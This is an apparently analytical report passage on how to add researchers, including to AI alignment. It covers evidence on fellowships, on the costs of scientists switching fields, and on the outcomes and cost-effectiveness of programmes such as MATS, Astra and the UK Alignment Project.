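After 1965, the best students were less than half as likely to become inventors as their predecessors. Bianchi and Giorcelli matched students on grades and schools, though the two groups could still have differed in ambition. But the fall was also large among all top industrial students, whether or not they took a degree. Before the reform, 7.4% of them became inventors, and students in later classes were 3 to 4 percentage points less likely to do so.

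The best students used their degrees to leave factory work for professions that had been closed to them. Compared with earlier industrial students, those with degrees were 4.3 percentage points more likely to become self-employed engineers, 3 points more likely to enter another self-employed profession, and 4.5 points more likely to work for central or local government. Technicians had worked close to the machines, and Bianchi told Kellogg Insight (2017) that part of their job was to make the machines a little better, which led to patents. One technician invented a device for testing industrial power screwdrivers. Only 0.6% of self-employed engineers ever patented anything, compared with 1.6% of employees in private companies.

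Bianchi and Giorcelli found that top students with degrees moved into well-paid industries, but finance was a small part of this shift. Banking and finance was only one of the five industries they grouped together, which also included energy and transport.

Weaker students mostly stayed in manufacturing and were more likely to become managers. Managers appear on patent applications more often than other employees. Some of the increase in patenting among weaker students may therefore reflect their position in the company rather than how much they invented.

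The drop in patenting among the best students may matter less than it seems. Of the 869 inventors from Milan, 301 also patented in the United States. US patents cost more, which suggests that these inventions were more valuable. Top students with degrees were no less likely than their predecessors to get a US patent, and the others were about 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to. The reform looks like a success if only US patents are counted. Italy also gained engineers and civil servants, and patents hardly measure their work.

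Italy's experience should concern a funder that wants research, though, because the most able graduates may be more likely than others to leave. A degree that qualifies someone for research usually qualifies them for other good jobs too, and the most able graduates have the best chance of getting those jobs.

### Fellowships and the people who nearly won them

The European reforms let people study who previously couldn't, or who would have had to move a long way. A fellowship is more likely to pay for training that would have happened anyway, because it usually goes to someone who already has a university place or could easily get one. The best way to find out whether fellowships make a difference is to compare winners with applicants who narrowly missed out.

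Jacob and Lefgren did this for both the NIH's research grants and its postdoctoral awards, which support scientists in the first years after a doctorate. They found that, among people who applied for the postdoctoral awards between 1980 and 2000, winning one led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 20%. A much larger research grant also led to about one additional publication.

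This measures output, so it is hard to tell whether the awards kept anyone in science. The awards might have given winners more time for research, which would raise output without adding researchers. Or they might have added researchers by keeping a few winners in science who went on publishing while similar applicants without awards stopped.

Pierre Azoulay, Wesley Greenblatt and Misty Heggeness studied the careers of 3,075 medical graduates who applied to train in research at the NIH between 1965 and 1975. They compared those who attended with those who passed the first round of selection but didn't get in. Participants were twice as likely to take a research-focused job after their training, and much less likely to switch later to purely treating patients.

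The interviewers may have chosen the applicants who were keenest on research, and adjusting for differences in their records can't fully correct for that. The United States was also drafting doctors for the Vietnam War at the time, and a place at the NIH counted as service, so many people had a strong reason to apply even if they had never planned a career in research. That makes the result harder to apply to other programmes, but it may also explain why this one changed so many careers.

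Applicants for the NSF's graduate fellowships, by contrast, have already decided on graduate study, and many have started it. Comparing winners with the runners-up, who receive an honourable mention, would therefore probably show little effect on who starts a doctorate, but it could show whether a fellowship helps people finish one or publish more. The NSF awarded 1,000 fellowships in April 2025 and another 500 that June, and it offered 2,500 in 2026. At $159,000 each, they were worth about $239 million in 2025 and $398 million in 2026.

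Freeman, Chang and Chiang found that when the fellowships were worth more relative to graduates' pay, more people applied and the winners had stronger academic records. So money influences talented students. But a student who applies because the stipend has gone up might have studied physics anyway on a research assistantship, in which case the fellowship only changes who pays.

The recent swings in the number of awards could help show whether fellowships keep people in research. Some of the students who won in 2026 would have missed out a year earlier, when there were 1,000 fewer fellowships. If the NSF kept the reviewers' scores, these winners could be compared with students who had similar scores in 2025 but missed out, to see which of them were doing research ten years later. The comparison would be cheap, though changes in the rules or in the mix of subjects between the two years would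 make it less reliable.

### Trained for the wrong employer

In the 1990s, many American scientists thought the country was training too many researchers. Universities employed thousands more people with recent doctorates than in the early 1980s, but the number of them in faculty posts had not grown.

The life sciences, where federal research money had grown fastest, had some of the worst problems. Romer reports that the typical doctorate there took eight years by 1997, two more than in 1970. The share of graduates in a postdoctoral post three or four years after their doctorate rose from 6% in 1973 to 29% in 1995, and the share without a permanent full-time job in science or engineering after five or six years rose from 11% to 39%.

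A National Academy of Sciences panel on biology concluded that the number of graduate students in the life sciences should grow more slowly, which complicates the case for the government training more scientists. Romer replied that these students had trained to work in universities when they should have trained to work in companies. He therefore wanted a larger share of doctorate holders to go into private research and saw no need to increase their total number.

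This explanation is reasonable for subjects such as computer science, where people with doctorates still had good job prospects. It is less certain that companies would have hired thousands more biologists if their training had been different, and Romer gave little evidence that they would.

The panel also wanted universities to tell students about their career prospects and prepare them for jobs outside academic research. It recommended moving money from research assistantships to training grants and other support that would give students more control. Opponents said publicly that nobody knew what the change would do. According to Romer, prominent scientists privately defended the existing system as essential to academic science because it made students apprentices to established researchers.

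Romer took that defence seriously because he thought doctoral training might be part of the reason people accept lower pay to keep doing science. A doctorate that resembled business school could weaken that commitment, and more graduates might leave science. So he proposed keeping existing doctorates as they were and adding separate courses in subjects such as bioinformatics, much as chemical engineering is separate from chemistry.

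Most of the surplus scientists stayed in research. A biologist in a third postdoc is still doing research, and there were more researchers in 1995 than ever before. But students could see how those careers were going, and a programme that keeps one generation in research on poor terms can make it harder to recruit the next. Freeman and Van Reenen think that long-standing problems with scientific careers probably deter many young people from science.

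### Which programmes add researchers

Programmes often report how many of their former fellows are still in research. That number can be misleading, because the easiest way to raise it is to choose people who were certain to stay. Suppose 90 of a programme's 100 fellows are doing research five years later, but so are 85 of every 100 similar applicants it turned down. The programme has added five researchers. If another programme has only 40 of its 100 fellows in research, compared with 15 of every 100 similar applicants it turned down, it has added 25.

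The cost of the additional research depends on two numbers. Let C be the cost of a fellowship, a the share of fellows who enter research only because of it, and y the number of years those people stay. Then

cost per additional year of research = C / (a × y)

This leaves out the researchers' later salaries and assumes that hiring them doesn't push anyone else out. At the NSF's $159,000, a programme that picks committed students might have an a of 5% and a y of 20 years, so each additional year costs $159,000. A programme for undecided people might have an a of 25% and an average y of only 8 years, so each additional year costs half as much, $79,500.

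The value of y also depends on age. Freeman and Van Reenen argue that when two research proposals are equally good, funders should prefer the younger scientist, who will have longer to use what the project teaches. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to training, although a younger person may have had less time to find out whether research suits them.

The programmes with the best evidence of adding researchers or inventors reached people who had a realistic alternative to research and whose plans could still change. In Finland, they were young people for whom the nearest technical university had been too far away. At the NIH, they were doctors who could easily have spent their careers treating patients. Each programme reduced a specific obstacle to a research career.

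A large fellowship for people who have already won a place on a good doctoral course changes much less. It may still be worth paying for, since it can free a student from a professor's project or let someone with children finish a degree. But a funder that wants more researchers, in alignment or any other field, would learn more by tracking the applicants it rejected than by tracking its fellows. If most of the rejected applicants are doing research a few years later, the programme was mainly selecting people who would have become researchers anyway.

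## What it costs to move scientists from other fields

A funder that recruits existing scientists from other fields can avoid most of the wait for new graduates. A physicist recruited into alignment research already knows how to run an experiment and write a paper, and probably wouldn't have worked on alignment otherwise. The funder bears a switching cost instead of funding years of education. This cost is the extra money, time or lost output involved in moving a scientist to a new subject.

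Suppose newcomers from other fields do half as much useful work as established researchers in their first two years. Each newcomer then does one year's less work than an established researcher would, whereas a new doctoral student may need five or six years to become an independent researcher. On these invented numbers, recruiting is much faster than training. But recruiting a physicist, for example, means losing the discoveries they would have made in physics, and they first have to agree to move.

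### How much money it takes

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH records to measure how willing medical researchers are to change subject for money. In the NIH's open competitions, scientists can propose almost anything. The agency also issues calls for research on set topics, each with its own budget. One call was for new technologies to study the microbes in the human body.

NIH staff told Myers that they used these calls to fund areas of science where the agency had no active grants. Congress also asks for work on particular diseases, but the calls are usually broader than its requests. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, the NIH's call for a Zika vaccine also covered many other dangerous viruses and bacteria.

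To measure how close each call was to a scientist's past papers, Myers used the method by which PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, finds related articles. It compares the topics in two documents:

similarity = sum over all topics of (weight in document 1 × weight in document 2)

A topic gets more weight if it appears often in the document and rarely in others. For example, two papers that both discuss an obscure monkey virus are more likely to be related than two that both mention disease.

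Myers then paired about 140,000 scientists with each call, which gave 20.2 million pairs, and checked who had applied. The average chance that a given scientist applied to a given call was about 1 in 1,800. In simplified form, the model is

chance of applying = α + σS + φP + δn

Here S is the similarity between the call and the scientist's past work, P is the call's budget, and n is the number of rivals the scientist expects. The term α covers other differences between calls and between scientists.

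A large budget attracts more rivals, which makes the funding call less appealing. Nobody recorded how many rivals scientists expected, so Myers first predicted everyone's chance of applying without that number. Myers then added up the predictions for all the other scientists to get the number of rivals a well-informed scientist would expect, and estimated the model again with this number included.

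In a version that uses each scientist's last five years of papers, one standard deviation more similarity brings 17.5 more applications per 10,000 scientists. One standard deviation more money brings only 4.1 more. If a call moves further from a scientist's work, the money needed to keep the chance of applying the same is therefore

σ / φ = 17.5 / 4.1 ≈ 4.3

standard deviations for each standard deviation of lost similarity. Without the adjustment for rivals, money would have looked even less effective, at 2.4 more applications instead of 4.1.

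Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), estimate that when the funding a scientist can expect rises by 10%, the scientist will accept a topic about 1% less similar to past work, an overall elasticity of about 0.1. A move of one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected funding.

That is a lot of money for a small change of topic. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A trial of a dengue vaccine in the same animals would be close to that work. A trial of a DNA vaccine against the simian relative of HIV, again in rhesus monkeys, is one standard deviation further away. All the calls in the data were for medical research, so the study can't be used to estimate the cost of a move from neuroscience to AI.

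Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. A funder could quadruple it by raising applicants' chances from 20% to 80%, without paying winners any more. But better odds attract more applicants, and applicants are mostly people already close to the subject. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

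### Why the price is so high, and what it buys

Myers also found that applicants to the calls were more likely to win than applicants for open grants, and that grants from the calls were about 9% larger in the first year than open grants in the same research area. When Myers compared grants to the same scientist, the difference was about 22%. If scientists could change subject freely, they would have crowded into the calls until these were no more attractive than the open competition.

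Some of that extra money may have compensated scientists for working on unpopular topics. If the NIH uses calls for proposals on subjects that scientists dislike, they will want more money even when the change is easy, and switching will look more expensive than it is. Moving scientists into a subject they find important or exciting could be cheaper, and some may see alignment that way.

Scientists who change fields may need new equipment, and a single piece of lab equipment often costs more than $100,000. A theorist who moves into alignment may need none. Other barriers are social. Myers cites research by Azoulay and co-authors, which found that when a scientist dies unexpectedly, people from neighbouring fields start working on that scientist's subject. One explanation is that some established scientists had been keeping newcomers out, an obstacle that larger grants wouldn't remove.

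Myers used the NIH's funding cutoffs to estimate what each kind of grant added, and found that grants from targeted calls led to at least as many publications as open grants. Myers concludes that more productive applicants may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research.

These applicants would have been hard to spot in advance. In Myers's sample, applicants to the calls had already published an average of 17.3 papers as first or last author, compared with 17.5 for open applicants. After the funding decision, applicants to the calls published 10.3, compared with 9.0 for open applicants. Only 20% of applicants to the calls counted as new investigators, compared with 26% of open applicants.

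Winners also kept working in their new direction, which matters to a funder that wants more than one project. But the result applies to calls for proposals on the scale the NIH used. If the NIH had spent most of its budget on such calls, it would have needed scientists from more distant fields, who cost more to attract.

### What happens to their work after they move

Ryan Hill and colleagues studied how well scientists do after changing direction in *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), which covers 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents. They scored each paper by how much the journals it cited differed from those its authors had cited before. A score of 0 means the same mix of journals, and 1 means no overlap.

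The further scientists moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new papers had. About 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 2% of those furthest from it. The pattern held across fields and career stages, and it has grown stronger over the past five decades.

Scientists might move because their old work was going badly, in which case their new papers would have done poorly anyway. The COVID-19 pandemic allows a better comparison because it gave even successful scientists a strong reason to change subject, and many did. Research on the disease attracted unusual attention, but even among COVID-19 papers, those whose authors had moved further from their earlier work had less impact.

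A *Nature* editorial argued that institutions should reward scientists for exploring new fields, according to Academica's summary, *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. Such rewards would make moving less risky for scientists but wouldn't improve their first papers in the new field.

Students who change subject are also at a disadvantage, even before they have built a reputation. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that doctoral programmes were less likely to admit applicants from other disciplines. The few they accepted were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional research. Admissions committees may therefore have had some reason for caution, because if they were simply prejudiced, the outsiders they accepted should have done especially well.

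The admissions penalty was roughly three-quarters smaller for students with a recommendation letter from someone who had published in the new discipline. This is only suggestive evidence that the letters helped, since a student with such a letter may already have worked in the field. But it fits the idea that newcomers need someone who knows the new subject to vouch for them.

Some evidence from machine learning, the field closest to most alignment research, favours moving. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied machine learning researchers after 2013, when deep learning was transforming the field. Those who stuck to their earlier directions published more, but their work had less impact. This disadvantage grew gradually over the following decade, so a study of researchers' first papers after a move would have missed most of it. However, the researchers who changed direction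 stayed within machine learning, and a biologist who moves into AI has much more to learn.

### Do citations measure value to the new field?

An evaluator for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, assessed an earlier version of Hill and colleagues' paper. In Kao and Reinstein (2025), *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, the evaluator praises the study's data and breadth but thinks the benefits of changing direction deserve more attention. The evaluator is also concerned that the rewards may come later and that journals' preferences change over time.

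The evaluator also questioned measuring how far scientists move by the journals they cite instead of by their fields. A statistician who applies a familiar method to a new disease may cite completely different journals after learning little. The measure would also hardly seem to register a move by someone who takes up a very different problem but still cites the same journals.

Hill and colleagues show that scientists who move far from their earlier work produce fewer highly cited papers than those who stay close to it. A funder with a neglected subject needs a different comparison, between what a newcomer would add and what the same money would add in its next best use. If every established researcher in the subject already has a job, that use may be raising their pay.

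In the field described earlier, where average pay is $100,000 and e is 0.2, project money costs $600,000 a year for each additional researcher. Suppose a newcomer costs $150,000 a year and is only 30% as likely as an established researcher to write a highly cited paper, roughly the gap that Hill and colleagues found. The cost of matching one established researcher is then

$150,000 / 0.3 = $500,000 a year

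This costs slightly less than $600,000, even with a severe penalty. The penalty should also shrink, because a second paper in the new field is a smaller move than the first. If newcomers eventually become half as productive as established researchers, the cost falls to $300,000.

Citations may also undervalue what newcomers bring. A mathematician who shows that a popular alignment method can't work could save many people time, but few would have reason to cite the proof after dropping the method. But some newcomers misunderstand the problem, so nobody uses their papers. Both kinds of paper get few citations, so someone who knows the subject has to read them to tell which is which.

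Scientists' reluctance to move can also be useful. Myers points out that it helps if the field they stay in later turns out to be valuable. Economist Daron Acemoglu has argued that scientists put too little effort into subjects that aren't yet rewarded, because someone else may overtake their work before it is. If moving were effortless, even more of them would follow the current fashion. A funder that attracts a scientist away from an obscure subject may therefore cause a greater loss than that scientist's citations suggest.

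### The Alignment Project

The UK government is using the Alignment Project's grants to bring other disciplines into alignment research. The fund had more than £15 million at its launch in July 2025, according to *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It later awarded £27 million in its first round, or about £450,000 per project.

*The Alignment Project*, the call for applications, welcomed people who knew the subject well and those "just beginning to explore" it. Universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply for grants. The AI Security Institute wanted contributions from fields including cognitive science, learning theory and information theory. Its advisers include a psychologist and a theoretical computer scientist known for work on cryptography.

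Organising the research agenda by discipline was perhaps the institute's best idea. In *Our priority research areas*, it advises readers to go straight to the questions for their own field, so someone who studies how people learn doesn't have to work out alone which alignment problems need that knowledge. In Myers's model, this increases S, the similarity between the call and a scientist's past work, and increasing S has much more effect than increasing the budget.

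This approach also makes it easier for scientists to do what they would have done anyway. For example, a theorist can describe a proof they already planned as alignment research and change little except the introduction. Smaller moves cost the funder less, but they may also change less of what the scientist does.

The UK AI Security Institute also gave newcomers expert help. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to develop their proposals with a research sponsor, and it can assign winners an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with. This help seems well suited to people who have good methods but know little about the subject. But newcomers had to be shortlisted first, and initial proposals were due only six weeks after the launch. People already working on alignment were more likely to have an idea ready by then.

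With more than 800 applications for about 60 grants, the average chance of success was about 7.5%. The money an applicant could expect was therefore

£450,000 × 0.075 ≈ £34,000

This isn't much of an incentive for someone with a well-funded lab in another field, although the first stage required only a short proposal.

The institute's account of the first round doesn't give the number of winners who were new to alignment, so the amount spent per newcomer is unclear. It would be about £900,000 if newcomers lead half of the projects, and £4.5 million if they lead only a tenth. Neither figure counts the good research that the other grants may have paid for. One of the programme's backers, Schmidt Sciences, said the project was meant both to help leading alignment researchers and to attract people from other fields, but the overall totals can't be used to judge how well it did either.

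The institute could find out fairly cheaply how many winners had moved, and how far, by comparing each winner's earlier papers with the funded proposal, much as Myers did for the NIH. If it repeated the comparison a few years after the grants ended, it could also see who had stayed in their new fields.

Scientists who move into alignment may find it harder to stay than the medical researchers did. NIH scientists who changed subject could apply for the agency's open grants afterwards, but alignment has no permanent grant competition of that size. The institute had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It does plan other academic grants. A professor who hired two postdocs for an alignment project in 2025 therefore has reason to keep the old research going too.

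### Paying the scientist to move

Some programmes pay researchers to change fields instead of paying for a project. The PIBBSS Fellowship, run by an organisation now called Principles of Intelligence, pairs researchers from subjects such as biology, neuroscience and economics with mentors in AI safety for a few months. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, has offered career-transition grants that can support people while they study or try out new work. OpenAI has run a six-month salaried residency for researchers from other fields, though it covered AI research in general, not just safety.

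These arrangements suit people who don't yet have a project to propose. A biologist who wants to know whether ideas about evolution apply to AI systems may need several months to find a good question. To compete for a project grant, the biologist would have to do that work unpaid and would then probably lose to someone who already knew the subject.

Abandoning a short placement also costs less. Suppose each placement costs £40,000, and one participant in four moves permanently because of it. The programme then spends £160,000 for each additional researcher, far less than £900,000. But the placement pays for only a few months of research, and someone else has to employ the researcher afterwards. If nobody hires them, the biologist goes back to biology with a gap in their publications.

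Established scientists have more to lose by leaving. A tenured professor can accept a project grant without giving up a salary, a lab or students, and can bring some of those students into the new subject. A fellowship that requires the professor to resign would have to pay much more. A postdoc whose contract is ending may need to publish in the old field to get another job there, so a year's salary may be more useful to them than a share of someone else's grant.

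The evidence favours project grants for established scientists whose work is already close to an alignment problem, provided the funder describes the problem in terms their field uses. Most of the people who respond to a call for proposals like this will already be close, and they can start soon. For scientists whose work is further away, the evidence favours a paid placement with an experienced alignment researcher, followed by the chance to apply for a project grant. Attracting them with larger grants alone would be expensive, and they would still need someone to help them learn the subject.

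No study has directly compared the two designs, and the case for mentors rests partly on the doctoral admissions data. A funder could test that case by randomly offering placements to some of the promising outsiders whose project proposals it had rejected. If those with placements were no more likely than the others to be working on alignment three years later, the money would be better spent on scientists who need less persuading.

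## What alignment fellowships do and where their participants go

A mentorship fellowship pays someone to spend a few months on a research project with an experienced researcher. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes such programmes as the most common route into AI safety research from outside the field. AI safety includes alignment as well as work on security and government policy. The best-known programme is MATS, a nonprofit that runs its fellowships mainly in Berkeley and London. It has 631 alumni and reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security.

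If that is right, leakage is low. It is much harder to establish how many of these people would have entered the field without MATS, and the estimated cost of an additional researcher varies tenfold across the plausible answers.

### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS had 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short, which left 1,991. Language models then scored their experience and skills, and 804 people reached the last stage, where they applied to work with particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them. MATS made 126 offers and put the other 63 on a waiting list. These figures come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. MATS's general description of the process gives a figure of about 600 for the last stage.

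Most applicants were interested in empirical research, such as experiments on AI models. MATS scored them with the formula

score = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S

Here R is research skill, T is technical skill and S is soft skills. MATS first multiplies R by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the research they applied for, by 0.85 if it is from an adjacent area, and by 0.60 if it is from a distant one. Suppose a machine learning researcher and a biologist from a distant area both score 90 out of 100 for research skill. The machine learning researcher gets 45 points and the biologist gets 27. That 18-point gap exceeds the maximum for soft skills. The formula puts scientists from distant fields at a clear disadvantage, even though MATS says it wants people whom traditional pipelines overlook, and it doesn't require experience in machine learning.

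Applications only weakly predict how well fellows will do. In three earlier cohorts, they explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, according to MATS (2026). A coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards. This is partly because mentors only rate people they have accepted, most of whom had strong applications. Still, it suggests that the last applicants accepted and the first rejected may be quite similar.

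MATS also looks for commitment. Its *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that applicants list the AI safety courses and programmes they have taken and how long they have been involved. They also rank the risks from AI, and MATS compares their ranking with its own. Among the kinds of references, one from an AI safety organisation best predicted whether a mentor would want the applicant. This way of choosing makes sense for a mentor who needs someone useful within weeks, but it favours applicants already on their way into the field, who are the most likely to have become researchers anyway.

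### Twelve weeks with a mentor

Fellows usually agree on a project with their mentor in the first few weeks. They write a research plan, and at the end they present a poster to other people in the field. Some mentors direct the work closely and others mostly discuss the big decisions. A research manager checks in regularly and helps when a project stalls. About 75% of fellows then continue for another 6 to 12 months with more independence, according to MATS (2026). These extensions account for about 60% of the time people spend as fellows, so MATS pays for a good deal of research as well as training.

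Fellowships take up mentors' time. In the winter of 2023–24, fellows reported that their mentors spent an average of three hours a week communicating with them, or about 36 hours over 12 weeks. When MATS asked mentors about taking one more fellow, 95% said it would take time away from their own projects.

### How other programmes differ

The *Astra Fellowship* lasts five months and takes place in person at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. It puts more emphasis on what happens afterwards, helping participants find a job or start an organisation.

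Anthropic, an AI company, runs the Anthropic Fellows Program. Its researchers propose projects that fit the company's research priorities, and each fellow chooses one to work on for four months. The programme began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and has since had more than 200 fellows.

SPAR is part-time and remote, so it can take many more participants than a full-time, in-person programme. Participants spend 5 to 20 hours a week for three months on a mentor's project, and they don't need research experience. SPAR, which is run by Kairos, had 309 participants from 55 countries in autumn 2025. It reports that 33% of people who applied to six to ten projects in that round got a place on at least one.

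Smaller programmes include LASR Labs in London, which puts fellows into small teams for 13 weeks to produce a paper, and ARENA, which teaches engineers the technical skills for alignment work in four to five weeks. MATS has added a residency of 6 to 24 months for people with their own research plans. Larkin reports that it pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, which is more like pay for a job than for a fellowship.

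The full-time programmes differ considerably in price. The last column of the table adds up pay and computing over the whole programme.

| Programme | Length | Pay per month | Computing per month | Total per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 | $8,000 | about $30,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027 (technical research) | 12 weeks | $6,400 | up to $16,000 | up to about $60,000 |
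| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 | about $15,000 | about $117,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | about $16,700 | about $15,000 | about $127,000 |

The autumn terms are from MATS's call for applications. Anthropic's fellows receive $3,850 a week, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. None of the totals includes staff or office space, and MATS also covers housing, meals and travel. An extension at MATS adds at least $46,000 in pay. If three-quarters of fellows take one, the average pay per fellow rises by about $35,000, even if nobody stays longer than six months.

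In nearly every case, computing costs at least as much as the fellow's pay. A fellowship with a computing budget is partly a project grant, because it pays for an experiment as well as a person's time.

### Who pays

Charities and private donors pay for most of MATS. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made the largest contribution on record to the two cohorts from summer 2024. It gave $3.4 million through the grants in its *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) and $2.4 million through those in its *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024). If the two cohorts had 100 fellows between them, its grants came to about $58,000 per fellow. Other donors also contributed.

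Governments seem to pay for almost none of this training. The funders MATS thanked by name in 2024 were foundations, an investment firm and individual donors. Governments contribute mainly as employers. Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute have mentored for MATS and SPAR, and former Astra fellows work there and at its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British government pays for alignment projects through the Alignment Project's grants and hires people whose training charities funded.

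Anthropic pays for its own fellows, and more than 35% of them have gone on to work full-time on AI safety at the company. The programme works partly as a four-month trial for new staff, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep paying even if every fellow would have entered the field anyway. A charity that only wants more researchers doesn't have that reason.

### What participants report

MATS first published a detailed survey of its alumni in 2024, with answers from 72 people, or 46% of those it asked. About half of the respondents had jobs or internships in alignment, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

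A larger survey in 2025 drew responses from 123 people, roughly a quarter of the 446 fellows MATS had supported by the end of that year. Of these, 106 could be matched to a cohort with application data. The respondents were volunteers, and there was no comparison group. People who are pleased with how their careers have gone are more likely to answer a survey like this, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound.

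Respondents credited MATS with helping them in these ways:

| What helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional contacts | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The analysis is unsigned, although its author evidently works at or for MATS. Skills came first in this table, but according to the analysis's summary, contacts and a stronger CV dominate the list and fewer people named skills. The summary is right only if the CV, contacts and references count as one group, with 75 mentions between them.

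It matters to a funder whether a fellowship improves participants' skills or only their credentials. Better skills let someone do research they couldn't have done before, while a stronger CV or a reference may only help them get a job ahead of another applicant who would have done it just as well. A reference from a trusted mentor still helps employers spend less time searching and make fewer hiring mistakes. But a fellowship that mainly improves credentials adds fewer researchers than the number of its participants who get jobs would suggest.

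The survey's figures on employers are too inconsistent to use. One table appears to show all 18 respondents from the latest group working at frontier AI companies and 94% of them working at AI safety organisations.

Chris Clay looked up more than 600 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that around 80% still worked in AI safety. Looking people up avoids the bias that can arise when only some people answer a survey. But Clay judged quickly and by eye what counted as AI safety, and described the result as a rough indication.

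### Alumni who work on AI capabilities

Some former fellows help to make AI systems more powerful. In its 2024 report, MATS listed three alumni who had described their work as "AI capabilities". Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third worked at a start-up incubator on companies meant to improve AI safety, which does not sound much like capabilities research.

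The count of three people may be too low, because alumni who had left alignment for capabilities had less reason to answer the survey. Clay estimates that about 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside their safety teams.

Someone who trains in alignment and then becomes a software engineer at a bank is lost to the field. A funder who thinks alignment research needs more time might consider it worse if that person went on to speed up AI development. Others would argue that a company building powerful AI is safer when its main teams include people who understand alignment. MATS alumni on pretraining teams could be speeding up development or making their companies safer.

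Safety research may become harder to distinguish from work that makes AI more capable. Anthropic's January 2027 programme includes fellows in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine learning systems, as well as in AI safety and security, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can be used to make models safer or more capable.

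### How many would have entered anyway?

At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its 63 fellows what they would have been doing that winter without it. Of these, 24% said they would have done alignment research on their own, 13% said they would have done it with a mentor, and 21% said they would have worked on something else at a technology company. So up to 37% expected to do alignment research that winter even without MATS.

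Some of the other 63% would have taken classes or finished a degree and entered the field a year later anyway, so not all of them were additional researchers. But people who try to do research alone may give up, so MATS could have kept some of the 37% in the field.

MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for that winter after alumni said they would have come for less, and the savings let it accept about 18 more fellows. About 35% of the alumni it surveyed said they would have taken part unpaid. That figure may overstate applicants' willingness to work unpaid, because alumni already knew how much they had gained from the programme and the survey missed people who couldn't afford to take part. Even so, someone willing to do alignment research unpaid for two or three months would probably have found another way into the field.

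*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) makes the same point about a later survey, in which the figure was 30%. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, checked what 17 programmes had published about their results. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. Yet the programmes reject most applicants and already have the scores and contact details needed for a comparison.

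Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if many of them would have entered the field eventually. It therefore deliberately picks the strongest applicants. Kidd also argued that any of them with a better option, such as a permanent job at an AI safety organisation, would have taken it.

Funders may know more than they have published. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed internal investigations of MATS. Its public comments are much less detailed. Coefficient Giving's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* praises the graduates of MATS, Astra and two other programmes and mentions one who won a best paper award at a leading AI conference. Such an award may reflect how MATS selects participants more than how it trains them.

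### The cost of an additional researcher

For a fellowship, the cost of each additional researcher who stays in the field is

cost per fellow / (share who stay × share of those who would not have entered anyway)

Suppose a place costs $50,000, 80% of fellows stay, and a quarter of those who stay would not have entered without it. Then

$50,000 / (0.8 × 0.25) = $250,000

Out of 100 fellows, 80 stay and 20 are additional. The next table keeps the share who stay at 80% and changes the other two numbers. All the values are illustrative, but judging by pay and computing alone, $100,000 seems at least as realistic as $50,000 when extensions are included.

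| Share who would not have entered anyway | Cost at $50,000 per fellow | Cost at $100,000 per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $1.25 million | $2.5 million |
| 0.25 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| 0.5 | $125,000 | $250,000 |

The share of participants who stay matters far less here. Raising it from 80% to 90% would lower the cost from $250,000 to about $222,000. But if MATS raised it by choosing more committed people, and the additional share fell from 25% to 15%, the cost would rise to about $370,000.

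The additional share must be measured among the fellows who stay, and a survey of all fellows could easily overstate it. Suppose 25 of 100 fellows would not have entered the field otherwise, but only half of them stay because they were less sure about it. The programme then adds 12.5 researchers instead of 20, and each costs $400,000.

Kidd's argument about speed can also be quantified, assuming that additional researchers stay for eight years and that the fellowship brings everyone else who stays into the field six months sooner. With an additional share of 0.25, 100 fellows provide 160 extra years of research from additional researchers and 30 from earlier starts. With a share of 0.05, the figures are 32 and 38. So if few fellows are additional, earlier starts could account for most of the research the programme adds. Six months for everyone is a generous assumption, however. In the 2024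 survey, only 10% of alumni said MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

### A cheaper programme with an outside assessment

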